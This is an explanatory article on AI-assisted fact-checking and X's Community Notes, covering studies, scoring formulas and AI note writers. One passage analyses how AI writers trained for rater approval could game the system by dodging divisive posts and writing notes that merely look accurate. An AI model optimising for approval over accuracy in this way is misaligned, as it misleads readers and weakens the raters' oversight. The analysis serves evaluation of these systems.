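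Fact-checkers also wanted explanations of the AI's uncertainty. A confidence score of 70% would be little help on its own, because the right response depends on the reason for the doubt. A fact-checker would need to search again if a document was missing, judge the sources if two of them conflicted, or look at the original post if the claim was ambiguous.

Fact-checkers have long been sceptical of automated verdicts. Nakov and colleagues report that Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, interviewed fact-checkers from 24 organisations in 50 countries. Most did not expect tools that automate verdicts to be used in the foreseeable future, and some thought software could never supply the necessary intuition and creativity. A wrong verdict could also seriously damage the reputation of the organisation that published it. Nakov and colleagues suggested using such tools internally, to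 set out the evidence and reasoning before a person writes the article. The interviews took place around 2020, before language models could write a passable fact-check. But in 2026, many of the fact-checkers whom Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed still wanted a person to approve anything drafted by AI.

### Convincing explanations for wrong verdicts

Explanations can also make reviewers worse at catching errors. In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), 80 crowdworkers checked claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. Those who read the explanations worked significantly faster and were about as accurate overall as those who used search, but they tended to follow the explanation even when it was wrong.

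The researchers also had the model argue both that the claim was true and that it was false, and showed people both arguments. This reduced over-reliance on the model, but people still did not judge claims significantly better than with a search engine. Showing explanations and search results together gave no advantage over search results alone. The study used crowdworkers and models that are now three years old, so the size of the effect may be different for professional fact-checkers or current models. A better model would give fewer wrong explanations, but the remaining ones could be harder to spot.

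*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two 2026 studies with newer evidence of the same problem. People in these studies often found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong. The paper distinguishes a plausible explanation, which sounds convincing, from a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation of a wrong verdict can help a reviewer find the mistake. In the Labor Day error, for example, anyone who read the judge's reasoning would have noticed that the verdict didn't match it.

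In the example of a million posts, if over-reliance on convincing explanations led reviewers to accept 30% of the mistaken flags, they would confirm 29,700 accurate posts as false. Even if they caught every false post the system had flagged, only 23% of the posts they confirmed would be false. Having reviewers read the retrieved passages before they see the verdict is a sensible precaution, although it gives up some of the time the explanation was meant to save.

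### Correcting the model's reasoning

A model may not make good use of a reviewer's correction. *Co-FactChecker* (Sahnan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model treats an inauthentic source as evidence and confuses a ban on assault weapons with a ban on all guns. When an expert points out such errors in a chat, the model often acts on only some of the feedback, and its earlier reasoning remains in the conversation.

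Co-FactChecker lets the expert change the reasoning itself:

1. The model searches for evidence and writes out its reasoning, a verdict and a short explanation.
2. The expert comments on the reasoning in ordinary language.
3. An editing program deletes or rewrites the faulty steps, and adds any general guidance at the end.
4. The model continues from the edited reasoning and reaches a new verdict.

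Sahnan and colleagues also offer a proof that editing can do better than chatting. Let L be the lowest expected error the model can reach once the faulty step is gone, and let β be the extra error that the step causes for as long as it stays in the model's context. A chat can only add text, so the step stays:

lowest error with chat ≥ L + β > L ≥ lowest error with editing

The proof is valid, but it assumes that the model can't fully disregard a mistake after someone has pointed it out. If it can, β is zero and the advantage disappears. Measuring β for a given model requires experiments.

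The automatic tests used 987 claims from four fact-checking websites and 172 Snopes claims that were neither wholly true nor wholly false. Another language model, with access to the published fact-check, took the place of the expert.

| System | F1, four websites | F1, ambiguous Snopes claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Model alone, with a search over many lines of reasoning | 0.22 | 0.27 |
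| Feedback by chat | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Co-FactChecker | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Editing scored 0.04 higher than chat on both sets, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so the difference in verdicts could be due to chance. The difference shrank to 0.02 with a larger model, which suggests that stronger models may be better able to use corrections given in chat. There is better evidence that editing improves the reasoning. An automatic judge rated the edited reasoning 3.64 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.64 for the chat reasoning, and people who tried both systems preferred Co-FactChecker.

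The scores are low given that the simulated expert had access to the finished fact-check. Part of the reason is that the websites use many similar ratings, such as "mixture" and "mostly false", so a model can interpret a claim correctly and still pick the wrong label. A real expert would not have the finished fact-check, but might notice things the simulated one did not.

### Human review in European law

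European Union law requires platforms to involve people in some of these decisions. Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users can complain for at least six months after a platform removes their post, makes it less visible, suspends their account or stops them earning money from their content. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

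This duty begins only when a user complains. Software alone can make the original decision, though the platform must give the user its reasons and disclose any use of automation. If a platform automatically removed all 108,000 flagged posts in the example, it would have to involve a person only in the cases where somebody complained. The Act doesn't specify how long the staff must spend on a complaint or whether they must look for new evidence. A reviewer who reads a convincing explanation and approves it might meet the requirement without catching the error.

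Users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, but its decisions don't bind the platform. Small companies are generally exempt from the complaint rules. The rules also have little bearing on most fact-checks, because a note that adds context to a post without making it less visible isn't one of the restrictions listed in Article 20.

### Supervising an agent

Caulfield (2026), who has spent eight years building automated fact-checkers, predicts in *Manual fact-checking is over* that by mid-2027 every fact-checker will be supervising a largely automated process that checks claims in batches. Caulfield reports running an AI agent overnight on 82 photos from X and finding the checks nearly finished by morning, and calls the results brilliant.

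One photo supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children in 2004, buying the video game *San Andreas*. The agent found a March 2011 interview indicating that Gomez had known Bieber for about two years. It also noticed Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind the boy, although the Xbox version did not come out until June 2005. The agent worked out which facts would make the caption impossible, so it did not need a source that already contradicted it. For an altered photo of the wrestler and actor John Cena, it found the original, taken on a film set in Melbourne, and matched the two images by the position of a car and the pattern on a wall.

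The checks are impressive research, and readers can follow the links to verify them. But Caulfield reports no error rate and doesn't compare any of the 82 verdicts with an independent fact-check. Many of the checks also relied on fact-checks that people had already written. The agent couldn't read SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated images, so Caulfield checked a couple of photos for it by hand. This took about 30 seconds and showed that an AI tool had made or edited a picture of John F. Kennedy in a back brace.

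Caulfield and the sceptical fact-checkers disagree less than the title suggests, since Caulfield also writes that the checks require human validation. At ten minutes per photo, validating 82 checks would take almost 14 hours, which is still far less than doing the research from scratch. Someone who skims the checks to save time will rely mainly on how convincing they sound. A newsroom could measure this risk by adding checks with known errors to each batch and counting how many its reviewers catch.

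### How Community Notes scores a note

On X, any user who joins Community Notes can rate a proposed note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. X shows the note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it Helpful.

The scoring program doesn't ask raters about their politics. It compares their past ratings and gives each of them a number for viewpoint, so that people who tend to rate notes alike get similar numbers. In practice, negative numbers correspond to the political left and positive ones to the right. The program then looks for the values that best predict all the ratings:

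predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for ratings that depend on which side the rater is on. The note's score is what remains after the program adjusts for that and for how generous each rater usually is. A note becomes Helpful if its score passes a threshold, which was 0.40 in the original published version.

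In a simplified example, 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1. The baseline and leniency add up to 0.4 for each rater. Each of the two notes below receives 80 Helpful ratings out of 100.

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Note's viewpoint | Note's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
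| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 0 | 0.4 |

For note A, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for a rater on the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for one on the right. The program attributes most of note A's support to the raters' politics, so its score stays low. For note B, the formula predicts 0.8 for everyone, and the note reaches the threshold, even though the two notes would have tied in a simple vote.

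The program also pulls every note's score towards zero, so that a few early ratings can't decide the outcome. In simplified form:

score = n × d / (n + p)

Here n is the number of ratings, d is how far they exceed the prediction on average, and p is the strength of the pull. If d is 0.5 and p is 10 (chosen for illustration), a note with 22 ratings scores 0.34 and one with 51 scores 0.42. Only the second passes the threshold, although raters like both notes equally. In practice a note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful and about five to become Not Helpful. Until one of these happens, its status is Needs More Ratings. Notes that many people have rated also keep this status if the two sides disagree.

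The formula does not compare a note with its sources, but raters can, and they do catch errors. Columbia Journalism Review found that an AI-written note about a September 2025 incident said Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. Another note called him a private citizen. Raters kept both notes from appearing.

### A field test of AI-written notes

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, which raters judge by the same rules as notes written by people. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own program for three months. A version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence about a post. GPT-5 mini then decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. It rejected 29.0% of posts because people were unlikely to find them misleading and another 6.9% for lack of evidence.

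The AI program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. The AI appeared to do worse, with 13.07% of its notes reaching Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes.

Much of this difference may come from timing. People can write a note as soon as they see a post, but X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it. When a post had both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time, and earlier notes collect more ratings. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings, compared with 22 for AI notes, and the pull towards zero makes it harder for notes with few ratings to get a high score.

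Li and Bakker therefore also analysed the individual ratings, and found that raters in the political centre scored AI notes about 0.10 higher on the scale from 0 to 1. Their model gives the AI's advantage for a rater with viewpoint v:

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087v − 0.190v²

| Rater's viewpoint | Estimated AI advantage |
|---|---|
| −0.5 (left) | 0.100 |
| 0 (centre) | 0.104 |
| +0.5 (right) | 0.013 |
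| +1 (far right) | −0.173 |

They conclude that AI notes received better ratings across the political spectrum. The averages for left, centre and right support this, but the advantage among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01. The fitted curve even implies that raters on the far right preferred human notes, though such curves are least reliable at their ends. Since the scoring program depends on agreement between the sides, a large advantage on the left and in the centre may not get many more notes published.

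Li and Bakker found further support for this reading when they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, which removes the effect of timing. AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 against 0.18), but the share that became Helpful did not differ significantly. The safest conclusion is that raters found this program's notes at least as acceptable as the average human note on the same posts.

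Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings. They were more likely to praise the sources of AI notes than those of human notes (58.2% against 51.2%), and less likely to call AI notes argumentative or biased (15.4% against 22.3%). Among raters who had criticisms, the share who called the note incorrect was about the same for AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%). The AI's advantage seems to have come more from tone and sourcing than from accuracy. Both kinds of writer cited Wikipedia in about 7% of their notes. The AI cited Reuters much more often, while people were much more likely to cite other posts on X.

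Raters also tagged AI notes as unnecessary more often (36.6% compared with 25.7%), frequently because the program had corrected a joke, satire or an opinion. R Street, a think tank, found in a June 2026 study of AI note writers that this was the most common criticism. In these cases the program failed to identify a checkable claim, an error that a human reviewer can usually spot at a glance.

### X's own AI writer

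By mid-2026, AI was writing about half of the notes on X. In May, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, counted eight AI programs writing them and worried that a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers now held much of the power in a project meant for ordinary users. X itself was the largest operator of these programs.

Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the Community Writer, X's program for writing notes, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which owns X, and have released the program's code. Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached Helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings. Raters still decide which notes appear, and the program gets its posts through the same interface as outside developers.

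Most posts don't need a note, so the Community Writer filters them repeatedly. The largest of its four feeds takes in any post that even one user seems to doubt, for instance by asking Grok whether it is true.

| Stage, largest feed, June 2026 | Posts |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| Judged likely enough to get a Helpful note | 116,649 |
| AI drafts a note | 76,787 |
| A note passes the automatic checks and goes to raters | 8,981 |
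| A note becomes Helpful | 946 |

The automatic checks dropped almost nine in ten drafts before any rater saw them, which saves volunteers a lot of time. Even so, only about one in ten of the posts whose drafts passed the checks received a Helpful note from the program.

At most stages, the filters estimate what raters will approve. One of the two writing models received extra training on notes that people had found helpful. Another model estimates whether a draft will become Helpful, and a further one monitors incoming ratings and can delete a note after only three. X also rewards this kind of prediction in other AI writers. It scores each writer by subtracting its Not Helpful notes from its Helpful ones and dividing by the total. A writer that scores 10% may submit 50 notes a day, while one that scores 20% may submit 500.

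Approval is a reasonable target for a system that depends on volunteers, but it isn't the same as accuracy. Even when the facts aren't in doubt, training for approval gives a program an incentive to avoid false posts that are likely to split raters along party lines, and the program may delete an accurate note on such a post if the early ratings are poor. It may also learn to write notes that only look accurate, for example by citing outlets that raters tend to trust. One of its filters compares the note with screenshots of its sources, which should help, but Miller and colleagues do not report how many of the published notes were accurate.

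Miller and colleagues have good evidence that AI has increased the supply of notes. The number of notes becoming Helpful each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had notes only from AI and 30% had notes only from people. Human notes did well on fast-moving topics and those that called for more nuance. Miller and colleagues interpret the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it, but in some cases nobody may have wanted to write a note.

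### Notes revised after feedback

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. The process is roughly the same as Co-FactChecker's, but it is public and uses volunteers instead of experts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) studied all 19,146 versions of these notes up to 5 May, covering 10,600 posts.

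The most common type of suggestion disputed a claim (40.1%). Another 21.4% were about whether the post needed a note at all, and 4.8% objected to the use of AI. Almost half of all suggestions contained neither a link nor a verifiable statement. Grok incorporated 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a value judgement.

The final versions scored higher on average than the first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. De and colleagues attribute this to the human feedback, but chance may explain some of the improvement. The system is quicker to rewrite a note after raters judge it Not Helpful. Some drafts get a low score by bad luck, and their next version would tend to score higher even if the rewriting made no difference. The lowest-scoring notes improved most, which fits either explanation.

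Only 1.8% of these collaborative notes became Helpful and reached the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The main obstacle seems to be a lack of raters. A note needs about ten ratings to become Helpful, but the median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions. Each new version also has to collect ratings from scratch, and only 40.9% of the people who rated the first version rated the second. De and colleagues propose carrying ratings over from one version to the next, with an adjustment based on people who rated both.

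Collaborative notes may also address harder posts. About three-quarters of the posts had no other proposed note, so even a few successful notes add some coverage.

### An election bot and a rumour about Los Angeles

In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026), a researcher with several years' experience of election rumours, describes building an AI note writer. The bot monitors requests for notes about American elections, looks for evidence and drafts a correction. Several models check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes to raters.

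The bot had difficulty finding even public evidence because social media platforms and many state and local government websites block automated visitors. If an election official explained an incident on Facebook, for example, anyone could read the explanation, but the bot could not use it until a journalist or fact-checker repeated it somewhere accessible. This problem differs from a lack of counter-evidence because a human reviewer could add the link in a minute.

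There may not yet be any published information to check a new rumour against. If a video shows a ballot worker doing something that looks odd, someone who knows what happened has to explain it, and officials are busy on election day. In 2020 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA provided such explanations quickly through its Rumor Control website, whose staff were in touch with local officials. A service like this helps AI note writers as much as human ones.

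An accurate note can still fail with raters. DiResta gives an example from June 2026, before the bot existed. Posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update to the count. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates 60 seconds before the group that included Pratt, and someone took a screenshot between the two updates. Across both, Pratt received 21,870 votes, more than either of the other leading candidates. Bill Essayli, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles under the Trump administration, reviewed the county's records and called the claim false.

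*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the same false claim about the election. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one of the notes correctly explained that the claim was false, and eight argued that it was true. By 10 June, none of the 60 had reached Helpful status. Nearly all had enough ratings, but the raters had not agreed.

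DiResta concludes that when one political side is committed to a false claim, its raters can in effect veto the correction. This is the most likely explanation, since the evidence was clear and came from sources on both sides. But the public data show how people rated the notes, not why, so some raters may have had other objections, such as disliking the wording or preferring another note.

On one of the most popular posts, X's Collaborative Notes tool first checked a slightly different claim from the one the post made. The post claimed that Pratt had received no votes from the 24,000 ballots. The tool's first note, citing NBC News and Wikipedia, confirmed that the results showed an update in which Pratt gained no votes, which was true of the screenshot. The tool later corrected the note, but no version had reached agreement when DiResta collected the data.

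Community Notes also failed outside Los Angeles. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found in October 2026 that 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the midterm elections had no visible note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). Only 13 of the posts had one. Elections are probably a hard case for the system. DiResta finds that it works very well on scams, miracle cures and out-of-context videos, where neither party has a stake in the falsehood.

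### What a Helpful rating establishes

A Helpful rating shows that people who usually disagree about notes agreed on this one. That is evidence that the note is accurate, because a false note would have to convince raters with different loyalties, any of whom can open its sources. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. The study predates AI-written notes on X and covers a subject with plenty of official sources.

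A Helpful rating is stronger evidence that a note is accurate when accurate notes receive it much more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose people and programs propose 1,000 notes, of which 800 are accurate, and raters judge 10% of the accurate notes and 2% of the inaccurate ones Helpful. Of the 84 Helpful notes, 80 are accurate, so a Helpful note has a 95% chance of being accurate, up from 80% before rating. Among the notes that don't become Helpful, 79% are accurate. The lack of a visible note is therefore only weak evidence that a post is accurate, because failing to become Helpful barely changes the chance that a note is right.

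The 95% figure depends on raters continuing to reject inaccurate notes. If AI writers trained on past ratings learned to make inaccurate notes as appealing as accurate ones, both kinds would pass 10% of the time, and a Helpful note would be no more likely to be accurate than any other. The share of notes rated Helpful would rise, which would look like progress, so fact-checkers would have to check a sample of published notes against their own evidence to find out whether the notes had improved.

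## How verdicts relate to the harm misinformation does

Even a correct verdict shows only whether a post's claim is true. It doesn't show that the post misled its readers, that somebody wrote it to deceive, or that it did damage, though people often take "false" to mean all three. A statement is false if it conflicts with the facts. It is misleading if it leaves readers with a false belief, which a true statement can also do. Intent depends on what the person who spread it wanted, and harm depends on what happened as a result.

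Each of these can occur without the others, as some invented posts show:

| Post | False | Misleading | Spread to deceive | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I've told my brother a million times to lock his bike." | Yes | No | No | No |
| "The museum was closed when we visited." The writer went on a Monday, when it never opens, and some readers think it has shut down. | No | Yes | No | No |
| "Voting has moved to the school." The writer made this up to send voters to the wrong place, unaware that officials had just moved voting there. | No | No | Yes | No |
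| A judge's home address, which a neighbour posts without thinking. | No | No | No | Yes |

A system that compares claims with a corpus deals only with the first column. With the right evidence, it would label the harmless exaggeration about the bike "refuted" and the judge's address "supported".

Real posts are harder to sort. Full Fact's *Fake video of woman complaining about church bells was made with AI* (2026) concerns a video in which a woman appears to argue that churches should stop ringing their bells on Sunday mornings because they disturb Muslims. Her argument is an opinion, so a system that reads only a transcript would find nothing to check. The falsehood is that a real woman said it. The video could stir up hostility to Muslims, but nothing in it shows whether its maker wanted that or only wanted views. Full Fact's *Video compilation of police tackling ‘scooter thieves’ is fake*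 (2026) debunks another AI-generated video. The verdict "fake" is correct for both, although the harm in the second is much less obvious.

Full Fact warns in its annual report for 2026 that people mislead with genuine information more often than they invent things, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

### Accurate headlines and vaccine hesitancy

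The best evidence on how much misleading but accurate content matters comes from Allen, Watts and Rand's *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). They studied 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook in the United States from January to March 2021, when COVID-19 vaccination was beginning. Facebook's fact-checking partners had flagged some of these links as misinformation.

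A link can change behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it persuades them. In simplified form:

impact = number of views × effect of one view on the intention to get vaccinated

MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how the team estimated the two parts:

1. They showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and measured how each headline changed their intention to get vaccinated.
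2. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine damages health.
3. The team used crowdsourced ratings and language software to predict the effect of all 13,206 links.
4. They combined these predictions with Facebook's figures for how many people had seen each link.

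The results appear in CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota:

| | Flagged as misinformation | Unflagged, but sceptical of vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links | Hundreds of millions |
| Estimated change in intention to get vaccinated, per US user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

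The unflagged content had about 46 times the impact of the flagged links, even though the flagged links were more persuasive per view. Given Facebook's roughly 233 million US users, the flagged links' impact works out at about 1.3 percentage points per view, close to the 1.5 points by which false claims lowered intentions in the experiments.

The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story with a headline that began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together, so it could have matched their combined impact even if each view was only a sixth as persuasive. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but most people who see a headline never open the article.

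These estimates are predictions about intentions, and translating intentions into actual vaccinations adds uncertainty to the team's exploratory estimate that up to 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content. Unflagged stories aren't necessarily accurate, since fact-checkers miss things, although many of the most influential stories came from mainstream outlets. Fact-checking may also have helped produce the gap. EurekAlert!, a science news service, notes that flagging curbed the impact of blatant falsehoods, so the small figure for flagged links doesn't show that flagging them was useless.

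A system that looks only for false statements would have missed the *Tribune* headline. The doctor was healthy, he died two weeks after the vaccination, and the US Centers for Disease Control was investigating, so each claim would be Supported. Like the post about the mayor's brother and his boat, the headline misleads by suggesting a link between the claims.

A better system might also check the implied claim that the vaccine killed the doctor. At the time nobody knew whether it had, so the right verdict was Not Enough Information. It would have helped readers more to know how often such deaths happen by chance. Suppose 10 million people get vaccinated, and one in 1,000 people like them dies in an ordinary year. About 380 of them would die within two weeks of vaccination even if the vaccine did nothing. A note giving this figure could correct the impression the headline left without calling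 the headline false.

There is a good argument against asking software to find misleading content as well as false content. The software would have to predict what readers will infer, and different readers infer different things. Newspapers also have good reason to report a death that health officials are investigating, and software that suppressed the story would hide a possible safety problem. Adding context is safer than removing content, but the AVeriTeC competitions showed that current systems are poor at recognising when a claim needs context.

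The study's results give newsrooms a practical reason to choose which claims to check first by their reach and what they imply about health, as well as by how likely they are to be false. A newsroom that considers only likely falsehood will check claims about microchips in vaccines before the headline about the doctor's death. Allen suggests that platforms review the accounts with the most followers first, and Rand advises editors to ask whether a headline will give people a wrong idea, as well as whether it is false.

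### Predicting which falsehoods could do harm

Fact-checkers have also tried to judge the potential harm of individual claims. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, an October 2026 study with the University of Westminster, examined 112 pieces of AI-made or AI-altered content circulating between January 2025 and March 2026. The content included videos, audio, images and false statements by chatbots, and people in the UK had seen it tens of millions of times.

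The study used a model by Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims*, from the university's media research institute, sets out its three questions:

1. Would someone who believed the claim have a substantively false understanding, or would they be wrong only about a detail?
2. Do enough people believe it to cause the harm in question?
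3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it?

The number of people who must believe a false claim before it does harm depends on the kind of harm. One person who believes a false claim about a medicine can take it and fall ill, and one person who believes a rumour can attack a stranger. Changing the result of an election may take thousands of believers. A false claim that few people believe can therefore be dangerous to individuals without affecting an election.

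| Finding | Items | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a substantively false or misleading understanding | 94 | 83.9% |
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Has substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm | 46 | 41.1% |
| Has no such potential, or very little | 66 | 58.9% |

At least 48 of the 94 substantively misleading items therefore had little or no potential for specific harm. The possible harms fell into eight categories: serious unrest or vigilante violence, abuse, financial loss, damage to health, relations with the police and courts, attitudes to climate policy, belief in conspiracy theories, and broader social and political attitudes. Full Fact counted more possible outcomes (58) than potentially harmful items because one item could have several. Thirty-nine of the outcomes could affect much or all of society.

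The figures describe potential harm, and the study did not measure whether any of the content caused harm. Full Fact calls the dataset a snapshot, so the 41.1% is not an estimate for AI fakes in general. The model also includes contributions to gradual changes in attitude, which are difficult to predict and even harder to disprove. One assessor might consider the scooter video harmless entertainment, while another might think repeated fakes like it distort people's expectations of the police.

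Researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison saw this problem when they studied how Africa Check, AFP and Full Fact tried out the model in 2024. Fact-checkers found it useful for choosing which claims to check, and some noticed harms they would otherwise have missed. But the researchers warned that it would be hard to get different people and organisations to apply the model consistently. They recommended keeping records of claims judged harmless as well as harmful, which would make it possible to test the predictions later.

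Such judgements also matter outside newsrooms. EU rules require platforms to counter "harmful misinformation", but there is no agreed way to decide what is harmful, according to CAMRI's *Peter Cunliffe-Jones joins panel on fact-checking and freedom of speech* (2025). The finding that most of these fakes had little potential for harm is still useful to a newsroom, because AI-generated content now makes up nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks (Full Fact, *What's the harm?*, 2026).

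### Sharing after a note appears

A verdict can reduce harm only if it changes what people do or believe. The effect on sharing is easiest to measure, because X publishes data on Community Notes and repost counts are public. Two large studies found that people share a post much less once it displays a note, but their estimates of the reduction differ.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, used *synthetic control*. For each post with a note, they computed a weighted average of posts whose proposed notes never appeared, choosing the weights so that the average had the same history of views, likes, replies and reposts as the noted post. The later growth of this average is an estimate of what would have happened without the note.

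Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, used *difference-in-differences*, which compares the change in posts that receive a fact-checking note with the change in similar posts that don't. Suppose a post falls from 100 reposts an hour to 30 after a note appears, while a similar post without a note falls from 100 to 80. The first post would probably have fallen to 80 anyway, so the note reduced its hourly reposts from 80 to 30, or by 62.5%.

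| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | March to June 2023 | October 2022 to June 2024 |
| Posts in the dataset | 40,078 | 237,677 |
| Comparison for each noted post | A weighted average of several posts | One similar post |
| Time after the note | 48 hours | 1 to 12 hours |
| Reduction in later reposts | 46.1% | 62.0% |

Both teams repeated their analysis with false starting times or false treatment groups and found no effect, as expected if the notes caused the drop. Their estimates probably differ for several reasons. Chuai and colleagues found that the effect grew from about 25% in the programme's first month to about 70% after 21 months, and most of their data is later than Slaughter and colleagues'. They also found a smaller effect for accounts with many followers (55.8%) than for those with few (69.2%), and Slaughter and colleagues measured the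 average number of reposts, which depends mostly on popular posts.

X's own randomised test gave a still lower figure. People who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost it. The test measured only individual decisions, but when one person doesn't repost something, their followers may never see it, so total reposts can fall further.

All these figures overstate how much a note reduces a post's total spread, because most sharing happens before the note appears. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that the average noted post had 1,975 reposts and would have had 2,234 without its note, a reduction of 11.6%. The two percentages together imply that about three-quarters of the reposts came before the note. In Chuai and colleagues' data, posts took an average of 6.25 hours to get half the reposts they would receive in their first 36 hours, while the median helpful note took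 18.1 hours to appear.

The timing of notes explains an apparent conflict in the research. Bozkurt and colleagues cite a study that found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts, and suggest that the notes came too late. A note can halve the sharing that remains and still make little difference to the total if most of the sharing has already happened. Faster notes would come before more of the sharing, and they also seem to have a stronger effect. Notes that appeared four to eight hours after the post cut later reposts by 68.0%, compared with 46.1% for those that took 20 to 24 hours. AI writers may therefore do some good just by being quick, though both studies ended before X allowed them.

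People also keep seeing a post after it gets a note. Later views fell by only 13.5%, which makes sense because X does not automatically show noted posts to fewer people. But Chuai and colleagues found that a note roughly doubled the odds that the poster would delete the post.

Some effects of community notes are unwelcome. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025), a review of the research, reports that notes lead to angrier replies and can draw attention to misleading posts, even gaining their authors new followers. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) found that authors don't lose existing followers either. An author who wants attention more than credibility may therefore have little reason to stop posting misleading content.

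### When checks improve people's judgement

Someone who doesn't share a post may still believe it, so researchers test belief separately. An effective fact-check should make people believe more true statements as well as fewer false ones. The usual measure is *discernment*:

discernment = share of true headlines believed − share of false headlines believed

Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 30% of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points, the difference between the two. Someone who believes none of the headlines scores zero, even though they believe no false ones.

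The best-known experiment on AI fact-checks is by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw checks by people, and others saw checks by ChatGPT 3.5 or could choose to see them. ChatGPT was good at spotting false headlines but rarely recognised true ones:

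| | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Overall, discernment fell by 4.5 points among participants who always saw ChatGPT's checks, but despite the paper's title, this fall was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 10.0 to a rise of 0.9). The harm was clear only where ChatGPT had failed. Belief in true headlines that it had called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Readers may have taken "unsure" as a sign that the story had some truth to it.

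Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. Belief in false ones hardly changed. ChatGPT failed to confirm true news, which fact-checkers also seldom do in practice. The experiment is weak evidence on whether readers respond better to people than to AI, because the AI's checks were much less accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%, counting "unsure" as wrong, compared with 50% for a program that always answered "false".

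A newer experiment had a better result. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tested AI fact-checks on 1,592 Americans and found that the checks made people's beliefs more accurate, with effects about as large as in studies of professional fact-checking. The AI checkers had probably improved. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's public bot agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. The version of Grok available to developers did better than the public bot and came close to the human rate.

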